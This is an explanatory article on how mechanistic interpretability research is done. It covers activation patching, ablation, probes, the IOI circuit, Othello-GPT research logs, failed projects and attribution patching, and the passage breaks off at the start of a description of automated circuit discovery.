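# How mechanistic interpretability projects spend their effort and where they stall

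## What is a circuit-analysis project, and what records show how it was done?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Its researchers study the numbers a language model computes between receiving text and producing a reply, rather than just the reply. The field is no longer tiny. Its workshop at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference, had over 600 attendees, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*.

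Much mechanistic interpretability work is circuit analysis. A researcher picks one behaviour of one model, looks for the parts that produce it, and tries to work out what those parts do. The work is slow. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that it takes computing power and researcher time and slows iteration. A finished paper is a poor place to learn how the research was done, including where that time went and whether it led to findings that other people can confirm.

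### Inside a transformer

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that became the standard subject for circuit analysis, has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

At each token position, the model keeps a running sum of vectors called the residual stream. The sum begins with a starting vector, and each layer reads the current sum and adds its output to it.

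Two kinds of component add to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position gives a weight to each earlier position (it "attends" to them) and brings over a transformed version of what the stream holds there. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144 in all. MLP layers work on each position separately. They consist of many units called neurons, each of which applies a simple nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the stream. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model gives it of coming next.

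The whole computation can be treated as a graph, with components as the nodes and an edge wherever one component's output feeds another. A circuit is a subset of these components, with the connections between them, that researchers claim produces a given behaviour, and that claim can be wrong.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token, which makes scoring easy, and there is earlier work to compare against.

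Wang and colleagues looked for a circuit for the task in general, and represented the task with sentences generated from 15 templates. Other researchers look for the circuit behind a model's response to one prompt. Both are called circuits, but a finding about one prompt may not hold for another.

### Measuring what a component does

This work needs a metric, and for IOI it is usually the logit difference, which is the score for the right answer minus the score for a chosen wrong one (here, Mary minus John). Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small had an average logit difference of 3.56 and gave the right name the higher score 99.3% of the time.

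An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't change when the same constant is added to every logit, which doesn't change the model's probabilities either. It also excludes questions the researcher isn't asking, such as how the model decides that a name should come next instead of "the" or "them". But this makes the model look more competent than it is. The right name got an average probability of only 49% in those sentences, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives GPT-2 small an accuracy of about 80%. A project that measures only the difference between Mary and John will find only the parts of the model that choose between them.

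Direct logit attribution is the least demanding way to look for those parts. The final residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs, and the step from the stream to the logits is linear except that the model first rescales the stream. By holding that scale fixed, a researcher can calculate how much each component's output adds to Mary minus John. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a worked notebook for a software library that lets researchers read and edit a model's activations, does this for eight IOI prompts. Only a few of the 144 heads stand out. Two heads in layer 9 push strongly towards the right name, while one head in layer 10 and another in layer 11 push against it.

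Direct logit attribution only shows the last step, though. If an early head detects that "John" has occurred twice and passes this on to a later head, the early head may be essential and still add almost nothing to the logits directly.

To find such a head, researchers run an experiment called activation patching. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect. The clean prompt might be the sentence above, and the corrupted prompt might end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes John the right answer. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, the intermediate numbers that its components produce. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted prompt, but replaces one component's activation with the saved clean one and lets the rest of the computation continue. If the output shifts back towards Mary, that component carries information about the difference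 between the prompts. Researchers usually repeat this for each component in the model.

To compare components, researchers normalise the result:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

In an invented example, the logit difference (always Mary minus John) is 3.0 on the clean run, −1.0 on the corrupted run and 2.0 on the patched run. The gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 3.0 − (−1.0) = 4.0, and the patch closed 2.0 − (−1.0) = 3.0 of it, so the score is 3.0 / 4.0 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the patch left the logit difference unchanged, and 1 means it restored the clean value. A negative score means the patch moved the logit difference further from the clean value, and a score above 1 means it overshot that value.

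Barez and colleagues warn that the denominator can be close to zero. If the corrupted run in the invented example had given 2.9 instead of −1.0, a shift of only 0.05 would have scored 0.5.

It is also tempting to read 0.75 as "this component does three-quarters of the work", which would be a mistake. A component late in the model takes its input from everything before it, so its clean activation brings the results of all that earlier work along with it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide based on their own practice, make this point and add that the experiment can also run the other way. A researcher can put corrupted activations into the clean run and watch what breaks. The two directions can pick out different components. (The guide also lists the technique's other names, among them causal tracing and interchange intervention, which is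 worth knowing for anyone who reads older write-ups.)

Ablation is a blunter method, in which the researcher removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero, but Wang and colleagues got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components depend on the output having its usual average value. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The head then still passes on that there is a name at some position, but not which name. Researchers can also substitute the component's output on some other input, which amounts to patching corrupted activations into a clean run.

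Ablation can also test a whole circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains, and they call the result faithfulness. The IOI circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, according to *Circuit Discovery* (Yao and Prakash, 2024), a set of university course notes that takes its figures from the original work. In that test, Wang and colleagues ablated only the attention heads outside the circuit and left the MLP layers running.

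When a researcher ablates one component, others sometimes make up for the loss. This common complication is called self-repair, and it can make an important component look dispensable. In GPT-2 small, for example, some heads copy the right name to the output only after the heads that normally do so are ablated.

### Three tools for reading activations

Heads and layers are convenient units because the model's designers put them there. Neurons are less convenient than they look, since a single neuron often responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

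A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one attempt to find better units. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called latents, drawn from a large set. Training rewards it for reconstructing the activation accurately and for using few latents. Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is most active and label it, for example, "words of praise". Training does not reward latents for making sense to people, so the label is a guess that someone has to test.

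A linear probe is simpler than circuit analysis. The researcher collects activations, labels each one for some property, such as whether the sentence's subject is plural, and trains a linear classifier to predict the label. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it.

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which learned features influenced other features and the output. Researchers typically replace the model's MLP layers with a sparse approximation, related to the SAE, and then calculate how strongly each active feature influenced later ones. The graph's accuracy therefore depends on how well the approximation matches the original layers. The graph also tends to be very large, and Barez and colleagues note that researchers must prune or group its nodes before anyone can understand it.

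### Finding the parts is not explaining them

Patching, ablation and direct logit attribution are all methods of localisation, which means identifying the components that matter for a behaviour. An explanation also has to include what those components compute and what information passes between them.

A high patching score for one of the heads in layer 9 would show that the head matters to the choice of Mary, but not whether it copies the right name, suppresses the wrong one or passes on something about word order. Wang and colleagues suspected copying, so they calculated what the head would write to the output if it attended entirely to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the top five tokens. The name was in the top five more than 95% of the time for this head and two others like it, but less than 20% of the time for an average head. This is evidence that the three heads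 copy names.

According to TransformerLens' notebook, patching identifies the members of a circuit but doesn't show how they connect. This limit is easy to miss because a heat map of patching scores looks like a result. Yao and Prakash relay a broader complaint from a Google DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a much larger model, that most existing work finds components with a causal link to the task but neglects the information that flows through them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a project as normally following a cycle of decomposition, description and validation, and a project that only localises components has not reached the description stage.

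This also affects how researchers spend their time. A program can loop through a patching sweep of 144 heads while the researcher does something else, but a person had to devise the copying test from a hypothesis about what those particular heads were doing.

### Who wrote down how the work went

Papers present a circuit and the evidence for it in an order that makes sense in hindsight. Readers need other sources to learn what the researchers tried first, what they abandoned and how long the work took.

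Research logs, the notes a researcher keeps during a project, come closest to showing how the work was done. Some record the hours spent. One covers a few days' work on a small model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A log preserves wrong turns in the order they happened, but it usually covers one person and one project, and the researcher has usually rewritten the notes as readable prose before posting them. Video leaves less room for this kind of editing. Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the patching guide, recorded himself in real time as he investigated a toy transformer.

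Retrospectives, which authors write after a project ends, are better records of their judgements about the work, such as what they would skip next time and which doubts they should have taken seriously. They are less reliable about how the authors spent their time, because the authors write from memory and already know how the project turned out.

Some researchers publish negative results, explaining that a method or research direction did not work for them. There is no better source on where projects stall. But a method can fail because it is bad or because the team used it badly, and readers can rarely tell which from a single post. It helps if the team also ran a baseline, which is a simpler method or a random control that any result must beat to count as evidence.

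Another kind of record is the re-analysis, in which other people rerun a published experiment or test its conclusion in a new way. Re-analyses are the strongest evidence of whether a finding lasts, but they contain almost nothing about how the original researchers spent their time.

Logs of AI agents are the newest kind of record and potentially the most complete, since the software can save every command and result. But an agent's model may have learned the answer in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a response from OpenAI's GPT-5 that describes the IOI circuit from memory, including the heads that copy names. The response credits the work to Anthropic, but it was done at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. If an agent using such a model "discovers" the circuit, its log is poor evidence of how circuits are discovered.

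A survey of interpretability researchers would help, or better, a study that tracked their time, but no published example of either has turned up. The closest is a questionnaire reported in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which asked 43 people about a recent project involving explanations of machine learning models. Only four of them (9.3%) had used mechanistic interpretability, and the questions covered goals, methods and difficulties rather than hours. Of the 34 respondents in the main analysis, 15 named not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation as a difficulty. Mechanistic interpretability projects may have the same difficulty, but most of the 34 were using quite different techniques.

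A more relevant study may be under way. Northeastern University's *Participant Information Sheet for Exempt Research* (2025) invites researchers to 15- to 30-minute interviews about their "pain points" with mechanistic interpretability, but no results appear to be public yet. Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* covers work tasks and hours, but for AI researchers in general.

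So the time figures come from the people who did the work, and they may be inaccurate. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Judging how much time a tool saved is harder than remembering how long a job took, but "this took two days" is still best read as an estimate unless the author used a timer.

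The record is also skewed towards success. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda remarks that most things a researcher could do are not fruitful. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often show carefully chosen examples and may leave out negative results and failure cases. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 explainability papers, mostly from 2023 and 2024, and about a fifth concerned mechanistic interpretability. That makes well over a hundred projects that reached a major conference, but there is no matching count of abandoned projects.

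Tidying is harder to measure, but one author admits to it. In the TransformerLens notebook, he brainstorms how a model might solve the IOI task and says he is "cheating somewhat", because he already knew the answer and was simulating the reasoning. Most write-ups probably contain some undisclosed tidying.

Finally, the accounts come from a small circle. Nanda wrote that notebook, co-wrote the patching guide and made the recording. By 2024, Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the IOI circuit paper, had moved from Redwood Research to Google DeepMind, where Nanda works. Experienced people in a few laboratories write most of the advice and train many of the newcomers who later publish logs, so five accounts that recommend the same habit may reflect much less than five people's independent experience.

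## What happens in a project from the first day to the write-up?

Researchers often start a project with a vague question and no hypothesis. They might want to know what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat, and they spend much of the project working out what to ask. This point is central to Neel Nanda's *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), which divides research into ideation (choosing a problem), exploration (finding out what to ask about it), understanding (testing specific hypotheses) and distillation (reducing the results to a few well-supported claims and writing them up).

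The scheme is based on his own experience, which by then included supervising more than 20 papers. He offers it as one way of working that suited him and others, and he doesn't compare projects that followed it with projects that didn't. It still helps when reading research logs, because a researcher who is exploring and one who is testing a hypothesis may run the same experiment for different reasons.

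### The four stages

Finding a problem can take a long search, or almost no work if a mentor supplies one. Nanda tells newcomers to borrow a problem or extend an existing paper, because choosing good problems takes longest to learn. A researcher finds out within minutes or hours whether a piece of code works, but may need months to find out whether an idea was any good. For people who want their own ideas, he suggests spending at least an hour listing at least 20, then asking how surprised they would be if a month's work on each of the best few turned up nothing interesting.

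Reading the literature does not fully prevent duplicated work. *MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026) is a fellow's account of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Without contacts there, the fellow would have pursued two good ideas that other people were already working on but had not yet published.

During exploration, the researcher tries to gain information by running many small experiments, plotting the results in different ways, reading examples and changing the prompt to see what happens. Nanda says that exploration often takes more than half of a project, and that a researcher should aim for a new plot every few minutes if the experiments are quick. He judges progress by how much the researcher learns per hour, so he advises changing approach after about two hours without learning anything.

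According to Nanda, junior researchers often get stuck early because they are still exploring but believe they have reached the understanding stage. They think they should have a clear hypothesis and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have neither. His follow-up post, *My Research Process* (2025), describes the opposite mistake, in which a researcher finds one plausible hypothesis and starts testing it before looking for other explanations, even though some results remain unexplained. Nanda thinks that at this point the most likely explanation is usually one the researcher hasn't thought of yet.

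But exploring without any hypothesis can produce results that the researcher doesn't know how to use. In a forum comment listing their mistakes, one learner described multiplying weight matrices together and graphing the results with no theory of what the network was doing. Some of the graphs looked interesting, but the learner had no idea what to do with them. Nanda's advice probably works best for people with enough background to come up with guesses as they go.

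The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. One of Nanda's example hypotheses is that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the token that marks the end of the turn. The researcher then looks for evidence that distinguishes the hypothesis from alternatives. A single striking prompt is good enough for exploration, but at this stage Nanda wants quantitative results, or at least randomly chosen examples, because it is easy to pick ones that support the hypothesis.

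The IOI project included such a test. Wang and colleagues had concluded that GPT-2 small identifies the right name as the one that occurs only once. If so, adding a sentence that repeats the right name should cause more errors. When they added one, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without an extra sentence. One author found these examples after about an hour of thinking. The team admits that it could also have found them without the circuit, by trying enough prompts.

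Nanda recommends writing a plan with a time estimate for each step, and setting goals for the whole project (months), its current part (weeks) and the next concrete result (days). He expects researchers to depart from the plan, and often to return to exploration when a hypothesis turns out to make no sense. He doesn't say what share of a project the understanding stage should take.

Nanda typically tells the people he supervises to start distillation a month before a conference deadline, partly because writing exposes gaps in the evidence, and a researcher who starts in the last week has no time to run the missing experiments. But he warns against thinking about the paper from the outset. Researchers who do so may choose questions because they will look good, or collect evidence that reviewers like instead of evidence that would settle the question.

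His own training programme suggests that 20 hours is enough for a first result, but that a paper takes months even for carefully selected people with an expert supervisor. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)* (2025), he asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on a research problem, and 20 at most, with up to two more for a summary. About 32 of them then get five weeks online, ending with a two-week sprint in pairs. The best eight or so get 12 weeks to write a paper, with an hour and a half of his time each week, and many take an extension of three to twelve months to finish it or write another. If a paper took exactly those 12 weeks, a month of distillation would be about a third of the time.

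### Twenty hours on Othello-GPT

Nanda's example of exploration is his own 2023 work on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on random games of Othello. Each game is a list of moves, such as "F5 D6 C5", and the model learns to predict a legal next move without being given the rules or shown a board.

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues had found that they could read the state of the board from the model's activations, but to do it well they needed a non-linear probe, a small neural network that is harder to interpret than a linear probe.

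Nanda treated the project as an experiment in doing research quickly, and he had the core results in about 20 hours over two and a half days. He knew nothing about Othello, so he began by playing against a computer for 30 to 60 minutes, which gave him useful intuitions, though he admits he could have stopped sooner. He then read the existing code, wrote functions to turn lists of moves into board positions, and removed awkward games, such as those where a player had to pass. He loaded 4.5 million games, though 10,000 would have been more than enough.

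The plots were a bigger detour. Nanda spent about four hours making them beautiful, including debugging an animation that stepped through a game. If those hours were among the 20, they took a fifth of the project. He thinks he could have managed with much less, but he doesn't regret plotting itself, and found it valuable to see the model's logits as a heat map on the board.

With the tools ready, he had no clear next step except to take apart a published non-linear probe, which looked like a lot of trouble. Instead, he ran direct logit attribution on each layer for a few moves of an arbitrary game. MLP layers 5 and 6 and attention layer 7 seemed to matter most (the numbering starts at 0, so layer 7 is the last). This was hard to make systematic because Othello usually has several legal moves, so there is no single right answer to compare with a wrong one. He tried comparing the average contribution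 to legal and illegal moves, but most illegal moves are obviously illegal, and an average hides the components that matter when legality is harder to judge. Comparing the extremes was no better, since that can produce a pattern even from random noise.

He made no progress by splitting the attention layers into heads or by looking at attention patterns, the weights each head gives to earlier moves. He did notice that some heads attended only to every second move. Since the players usually alternate, this was a clue to the eventual answer, but he didn't recognise it.

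He turned to activation patching and got stuck again. He wanted two games with similar boards and a few key differences in their moves, but every game must be a legal sequence, and changing an early move changes everything after it. He gave up on finding a principled pair and instead took the first 30 moves of one game and changed only the last, from H0 to G0. This changed C0 from a legal next move to an illegal one, so he could use the C0 logit as the metric. He acknowledges that this was an extremely narrow thing to study.

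Patching whole layers showed that MLP layers 0, 5 and 6 mattered a lot, attention layer 7 and MLP layer 4 mattered a little, and the rest didn't matter. Nanda expected attention to be easier to understand than MLP layers, so he compared attention patterns between the two runs, but he saw nothing of interest. In hindsight, he can see alternating bands in that plot, the same clue again. He then calculated how each neuron's direct contribution to C0 differed between the runs, and this worked much better. Most neurons made no difference, which left him with about ten to understand.

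He promptly got sidetracked and looked at neurons in general, with no particular goal. Many seemed to be connected to a single output move. When he lost momentum, he went back to patching, starting with heads. One in layer 7 stood out, but he learned little from it. He then turned to neurons. The model has about 16,000 of them, too many to patch one by one in reasonable time, so he tried only those whose activations had changed most.

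The result depended on the direction of the patch. When Nanda put corrupted activations into the clean run, no single neuron was necessary, but when he put clean activations into the corrupted run, one neuron, L5N1393 (neuron 1393 in layer 5), recovered 75% of the effect by itself. Both results are possible if several neurons carry the same information, because the model can then lose any one of them without much harm, and restoring one may be enough. Nanda suspects that dropout, a training technique that randomly switches units off, encourages this duplication.

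The 75% was much more than the neuron added to the logit directly, so most of the neuron's effect had to pass through later components. Nanda traced some of it to the last MLP layer. In both ordinary runs, a strongly negative neuron dominated that layer's contribution to C0, but in the patched run this negative contribution was much weaker. He guessed that the layer was compensating for dropout, decided that this wasn't very interesting and moved on. That was reasonable with 20 hours to work, but it left some of the 75% unexplained, and that part seems to have come from a reaction that neither game produces on its own.

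He then asked what L5N1393 responds to. He first wanted to run tens of thousands of games and collect the positions where the neuron was most active, but he settled for the top 30 positions from 50 games, or 3,000 moves. He gives the figure as 100 games in his list of lessons, which weakly suggests that he tidied up his notes afterwards. He averaged the board over those 30 positions in three ways: whether each square was occupied, whether it was black or white, and whether it was black or white with the colours swapped on every second move.

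The third version clearly showed that D1 held one of the opponent's discs and E2 held one belonging to the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so a disc on C0 would trap the one on D1. The neuron was detecting one of the ways C0 can be a legal move.

Swapping the colours was the most important step in the project, and Nanda doesn't remember exactly how he thought of it. He had seen that the neuron was active on alternate moves, odd ones in some games and even ones in others. He had also seen that some of the top examples had black on D1 and white on E2, while others had the reverse. He wrote "Omg idea!" in his notes when the idea came to him, just after deciding to study a different neuron.

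The idea was that the model represents each disc as "mine" or "theirs" relative to the player to move, rather than as black or white. This would explain why linear probes had done badly. Suppose the activation along a direction in the residual stream is +1 when a square is mine and −1 when it is theirs. A black disc then gives +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe trained on all moves to detect black discs would have to give the same answer for +1 and −1, which it can't do, but a probe for "mine" wouldn't have this problem.

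Nanda had checked a few other neurons by then, and his instinct was to check many more before going further. But he was late for work, so he decided to train a linear probe straight away, which he had never done. He took shortcuts, picking layer 6 because it seemed late enough, guessing the training settings, training separate probes on odd and even moves because that was easier to code, and tracking progress on one arbitrary square. The code worked on its first long run, and the training curves made it obvious that the probes were succeeding.

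Training the new probes was itself a severe test of the pattern seen in a few neurons. If the pattern had been a coincidence, the new probes would probably have done as badly as the old ones. Looking at another 20 neurons would have been safer but less informative.

Nanda doesn't know whether working this fast is good advice, especially for beginners, because he had the experience to judge which checks he could postpone. He thinks he was lucky that the project was so fruitful, and he cautions against generalising from one example. The task was algorithmic, so there was always a correct board to compare against and he could invent inputs at will. Research on ordinary language rarely has both advantages. The log can illustrate the four-stage scheme but can't confirm it, because Nanda wrote the scheme two years later, partly from experiences like this one.

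### A second sprint, on a smaller board

Alfred Wong's work in 2025 is a partial check on Nanda's result and a useful comparison for Nanda's timings. Wong was new to mechanistic interpretability and began with a replication. He trained his own model, with eight layers and 6 million parameters, on two million random games of Othello on a six-by-six board. By his estimate, the computation needed to run such a model grows with the sixth power of the board's width, so the six-by-six board needs less than a fifth as much as the standard eight-by-eight board. The model's top choice was a legal move 99.97% of the time.

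A linear probe could tell "theirs" from "mine" in this model with 99.1% accuracy. Wong also found a neuron much like L5N1393, which is active when F2 is empty, F3 is theirs and F4 is mine, and which raises the score for F2. These results are decent evidence for Nanda's central finding because they come from a new model and a different board size, but they aren't fully independent, since Wong followed Nanda's methods.

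Wong then tried to find out how the model works out the board, and got stuck. His first theory was that each layer updates the board by one move, but that would need 31 layers, and the model seemed to need only about five. His second theory was that the model computes simple features in parallel and combines them later. This led him to train a lot of probes, which he says were not very useful in the end. His code was getting messy, and he felt he had found nothing concrete.

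He used the application to Nanda's programme as a deadline and gave himself 16 hours over two days. He also narrowed the question from how the model computes the whole board to how it computes which squares are empty. He trained one probe for squares that are empty now and another for squares that were empty a move ago, and subtracted one from the other to get a direction for the latest move. He then measured how much of each attention head's output lay along the "empty" directions. Head 5 in layer 2 scored highest, and more than half of the variance in its output lay along a single direction, the one for whether square D5 is empty.

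He ran out of time before he could show clearly how the head worked, and he calls the original conclusion lacklustre. In quick follow-ups after the sprint, he trained a probe directly on the latest move and discovered that one of his assumptions was wrong. He had been using the model's original position vectors to interpret layer 2, but they no longer meant anything by that layer, so he trained a new probe for position. These changes let him describe the mechanism. If there was an earlier move on D5, the head attends to it and writes that D5 is occupied. Otherwise it attends to the first position and writes that D5 is empty.

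The two time figures cover different work. Nanda's 20 hours include learning the game and building his tools, while Wong's 16 exclude the replication, the probes that led nowhere and the follow-ups that rescued the result. That excluded work was most of the project, so the 16 hours understate how long a newcomer would need to explain an attention head.

Nanda found his neuron by patching, so he knew from the start that it could change the output. Wong chose his head by what it writes and never ablated it to see whether the model would get worse. It might not, because the model has already computed which squares are empty by the end of the first attention layer. Wong raises this puzzle and suggests ablation as the next step. He also read the literature only after the sprint, when he found a paper on a method that might have automated part of his search, and he recommends reading first.

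### Projects that came to nothing

Both Othello projects reached a result, which is unusual. One of the better sources on failed projects is *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), in which a researcher who writes as BorisTheBrave describes three projects from a sabbatical. It doesn't record hours worked or include daily entries, but it gives reasons for dropping each project.

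The first project started from a paper that had found a structure in how language models represent numbers for addition. Multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their logarithms, so BorisTheBrave wondered whether models multiply in a similar way. The existing code needed changes because one of its main techniques didn't suit logarithms. The project found a direction in the activations that tracked the logarithm of a number, but ablation experiments showed no significant effect, and there was no sign of the circular patterns reported in the addition paper. BorisTheBrave later decided that multiplication probably works differently, partly because transformers can't easily compute logarithms.

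About halfway through, this project produced what looked like a finding. A write-up that covered the direction but not the ablations would have read as a modest success.

In the second project, BorisTheBrave trained a toy model to memorise random true-or-false facts and tried to work out how it stored them. Nanda had warned that the problem was "cursed", and Google DeepMind had put considerable effort into it. BorisTheBrave found that the model exploited coincidences among the random facts, so its circuits had no meaning beyond those coincidences, which may explain why the problem is so hard. BorisTheBrave also measured how much the models could store, about two bits per parameter, and later learned that this was a standard result.

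The third project looked at ITDA, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that is much easier to train. BorisTheBrave reduced its reconstruction error by 10%, but wasn't convinced that its features were good enough to justify more time, and had other things to do.

A commenter objected that these projects hardly count as failures, since each has a write-up and most failed projects never get that far. The commenter was more curious about projects that had ended earlier, and had looked for an obvious blunder or an embarrassing decision but found none. The criticism is fair, and it applies to most published failures.

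Reports of longer failures give even less detail. Daniel Tan wrote at the end of 2024 that he had spent six months on mechanistic interpretability and hadn't got very far. The mundane causes he lists include a lack of good mentors and collaborators, poor self-management and mediocre research taste (judgement about what is worth pursuing). The lack of mentors fits Nanda's view that beginners should rely on a mentor's judgement, but this is one person's explanation of his own lack of progress.

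Day-by-day journals show the kind of work that all these accounts compress. In *Thomas Kwa's research journal*, Kwa and Garriga-alonso discuss Kwa's projects as he works on them. On one Monday in November 2023, a single benchmark is running after a few hours of work, and the rest should follow the next day. Kwa is also worried that a method could score well on artificial models and badly on trained ones, which would make the project "messy and slow", but he doesn't yet know whether this will matter.

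### Choosing tasks under the streetlight

Othello has exact rules, and the IOI task has nearly exact ones. Researchers prefer such problems for practical reasons. The IOI researchers say in a post about lessons from the project that picking the task was a large part of the work, and that they chose this one largely because it was crisp and algorithmic.

Researchers give several reasons for choosing algorithmic tasks. An algorithmic task has discrete steps, so the model is more likely to handle it with distinct components that a researcher can tell apart. One circuit is also more likely to produce most of the behaviour, whereas a less structured behaviour, such as predicting which words tend to follow others, may come from many small heuristics spread across the model. Researchers can also use templates to generate thousands of matched prompts for patching.

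"Interpretability in the Wild" studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small to get evidence that this kind of analysis could work on a real language model, and because the lessons seemed more likely to carry over to larger ones. A toy model trained only on IOI would have been easier to study and could have been understood more completely, since it would have had no other behaviours to get in the way.

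They call the approach "streetlight interpretability", after the habit of searching where the light is good. Researchers study behaviours they already know about and expect to be able to explain, while the model has many others that nobody has noticed. The authors conclude that IOI, the behaviour they studied, is probably a poor guide to how hard interpretability is in general and probably not typical of the behaviours that people most need to understand.

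Even though the task was chosen because it was easy to study, it was less uniform than it looked. The standard deviation of the logit difference was about 40%, and the researchers had no good explanation for the variation. They suspect that the model uses subtly different circuits for different templates. The meaning of the sentence may also matter. If Elizabeth decides to give someone a bone, the sentence could plausibly continue with "a dog", but if she gives a kiss, a person's name is more likely. The published circuit may just be the one that was most active across all the sentences.

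The selection effect also matters when interpreting the logs. BorisTheBrave's memorisation project studied a task about as far from algorithmic as a toy model can get, because random facts follow no rule, and it ended without an explanation of the circuits. One failure is weak evidence, but researchers who follow the usual advice will seldom attempt such problems, so we can learn little from the published success rate about how such attempts would go.

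In 2023 Nanda recommended algorithmic tasks as a way to get more insight per hour, but by September 2025 he was advising people against studying toy models trained on them, except as practice. He argues that researchers already know such models are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more specific findings will carry over to real models.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which his team published in December 2025, recommends choosing problems by their usefulness. A focused project starts from a proxy task, such as discovering the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. An exploratory project can start from curiosity, but it should have a time limit and use a proxy task to check its findings. In both cases the team advises trying simple methods first, including prompting the model. A proxy task still needs an answer that researchers can check, so this approach also favours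 some problems over others.

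## Which tasks take the most time?

Which tasks take the most time depends on the size of the model and how much of other people's work a researcher can reuse. On a large model without ready-made tools, engineering and training can take up much of a project before anyone learns about a circuit. On a small, well-supported model, most of that work is already done, and reading the results takes the most time. The published figures are scattered and few measure hours of human work, but they suggest that computing takes much less time than it used to, while reading the results has not sped up as much.

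### Running every patch

Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component tested. Patching each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at every position of a 15-token prompt takes 144 × 15 = 2,160 runs. If each run took a hundredth of a second (an assumption for illustration), the sweep would finish in about 22 seconds, which is manageable.

Sweeping over smaller components takes much longer. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so the same sweep over neurons takes 552,960 runs per prompt, or about an hour and a half at the assumed speed.

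Researchers also want to know which heads pass information to which others. A head can only send information to heads in later layers. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 pairs of heads. The later head uses its input to compute queries, keys and values. Its queries and keys determine which positions it attends to, and its values determine what it copies from them. Testing these three inputs separately triples the count to 28,512 links, without separating positions or including MLP layers.

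GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the same family, has 48 layers of 25 heads. That makes 705,000 pairs, about 74 times as many, and each run takes roughly 12 times as much computation, so testing every pair takes around 900 times as much. Running many patches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

### Estimating the patches instead

Attribution patching replaces all these runs with an estimate based on the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric changes as each number in an activation changes. A backward pass, the calculation used to train models, produces the gradients for every activation at once.

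Take one component and let m(a) be the metric on the corrupted prompt when that component's activation is a and the model recomputes everything after it. Ordinary patching measures m(clean activation) − m(corrupted activation). If m were a straight line between those two points, the difference would be the change in the activation multiplied by the slope. Attribution patching assumes that it is:

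estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) · gradient of the metric on the corrupted run

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Suppose the activation is (1, 0) on the corrupted run and (3, 1) on the clean run, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2). The change in activation is (2, 1), so the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = 0.8.

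The researcher needs one forward pass on the clean prompt, one on the corrupted prompt and one backward pass from the metric on the corrupted run. Those three passes are enough for all 144 heads or all 36,864 neurons, and also for the links between heads, because the researcher can multiply the change in an earlier head's output by the gradient at a later head's input.

The estimate is best when the change is small, as it often is for a single head or neuron. It is less reliable for the whole residual stream, where a patch changes a lot at once and later layers don't respond in proportion. It can also fail badly when a head already puts almost all its attention on one position. For example, if a head gives two positions scores of 10 and 0, over 99.99% of its attention goes to the first. Patching the 10 to −10 would move nearly all of that attention to the second position, but the linear estimate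 predicts a shift of only about 0.09 percentage points, because small changes to the original scores barely affect attention.

A sensible precaution is to use the estimates to shortlist components and then run real patches on them. This catches components that the estimates overrate, but a component that they badly underrate may never reach the shortlist. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the main methods paper for Anthropic's attribution graphs, reports that later researchers have improved the approximation.

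### Letting a program prune the circuit

A list of scores is not yet a circuit, since someone has to decide which connections to keep. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated that decision with a method called automated circuit discovery, or ACDC. It starts with the whole model and removes connections one at a time:

1. The researcher chooses a task, a set of matched clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold for how much damage is acceptable. The program represents the model as a graph of components and links.
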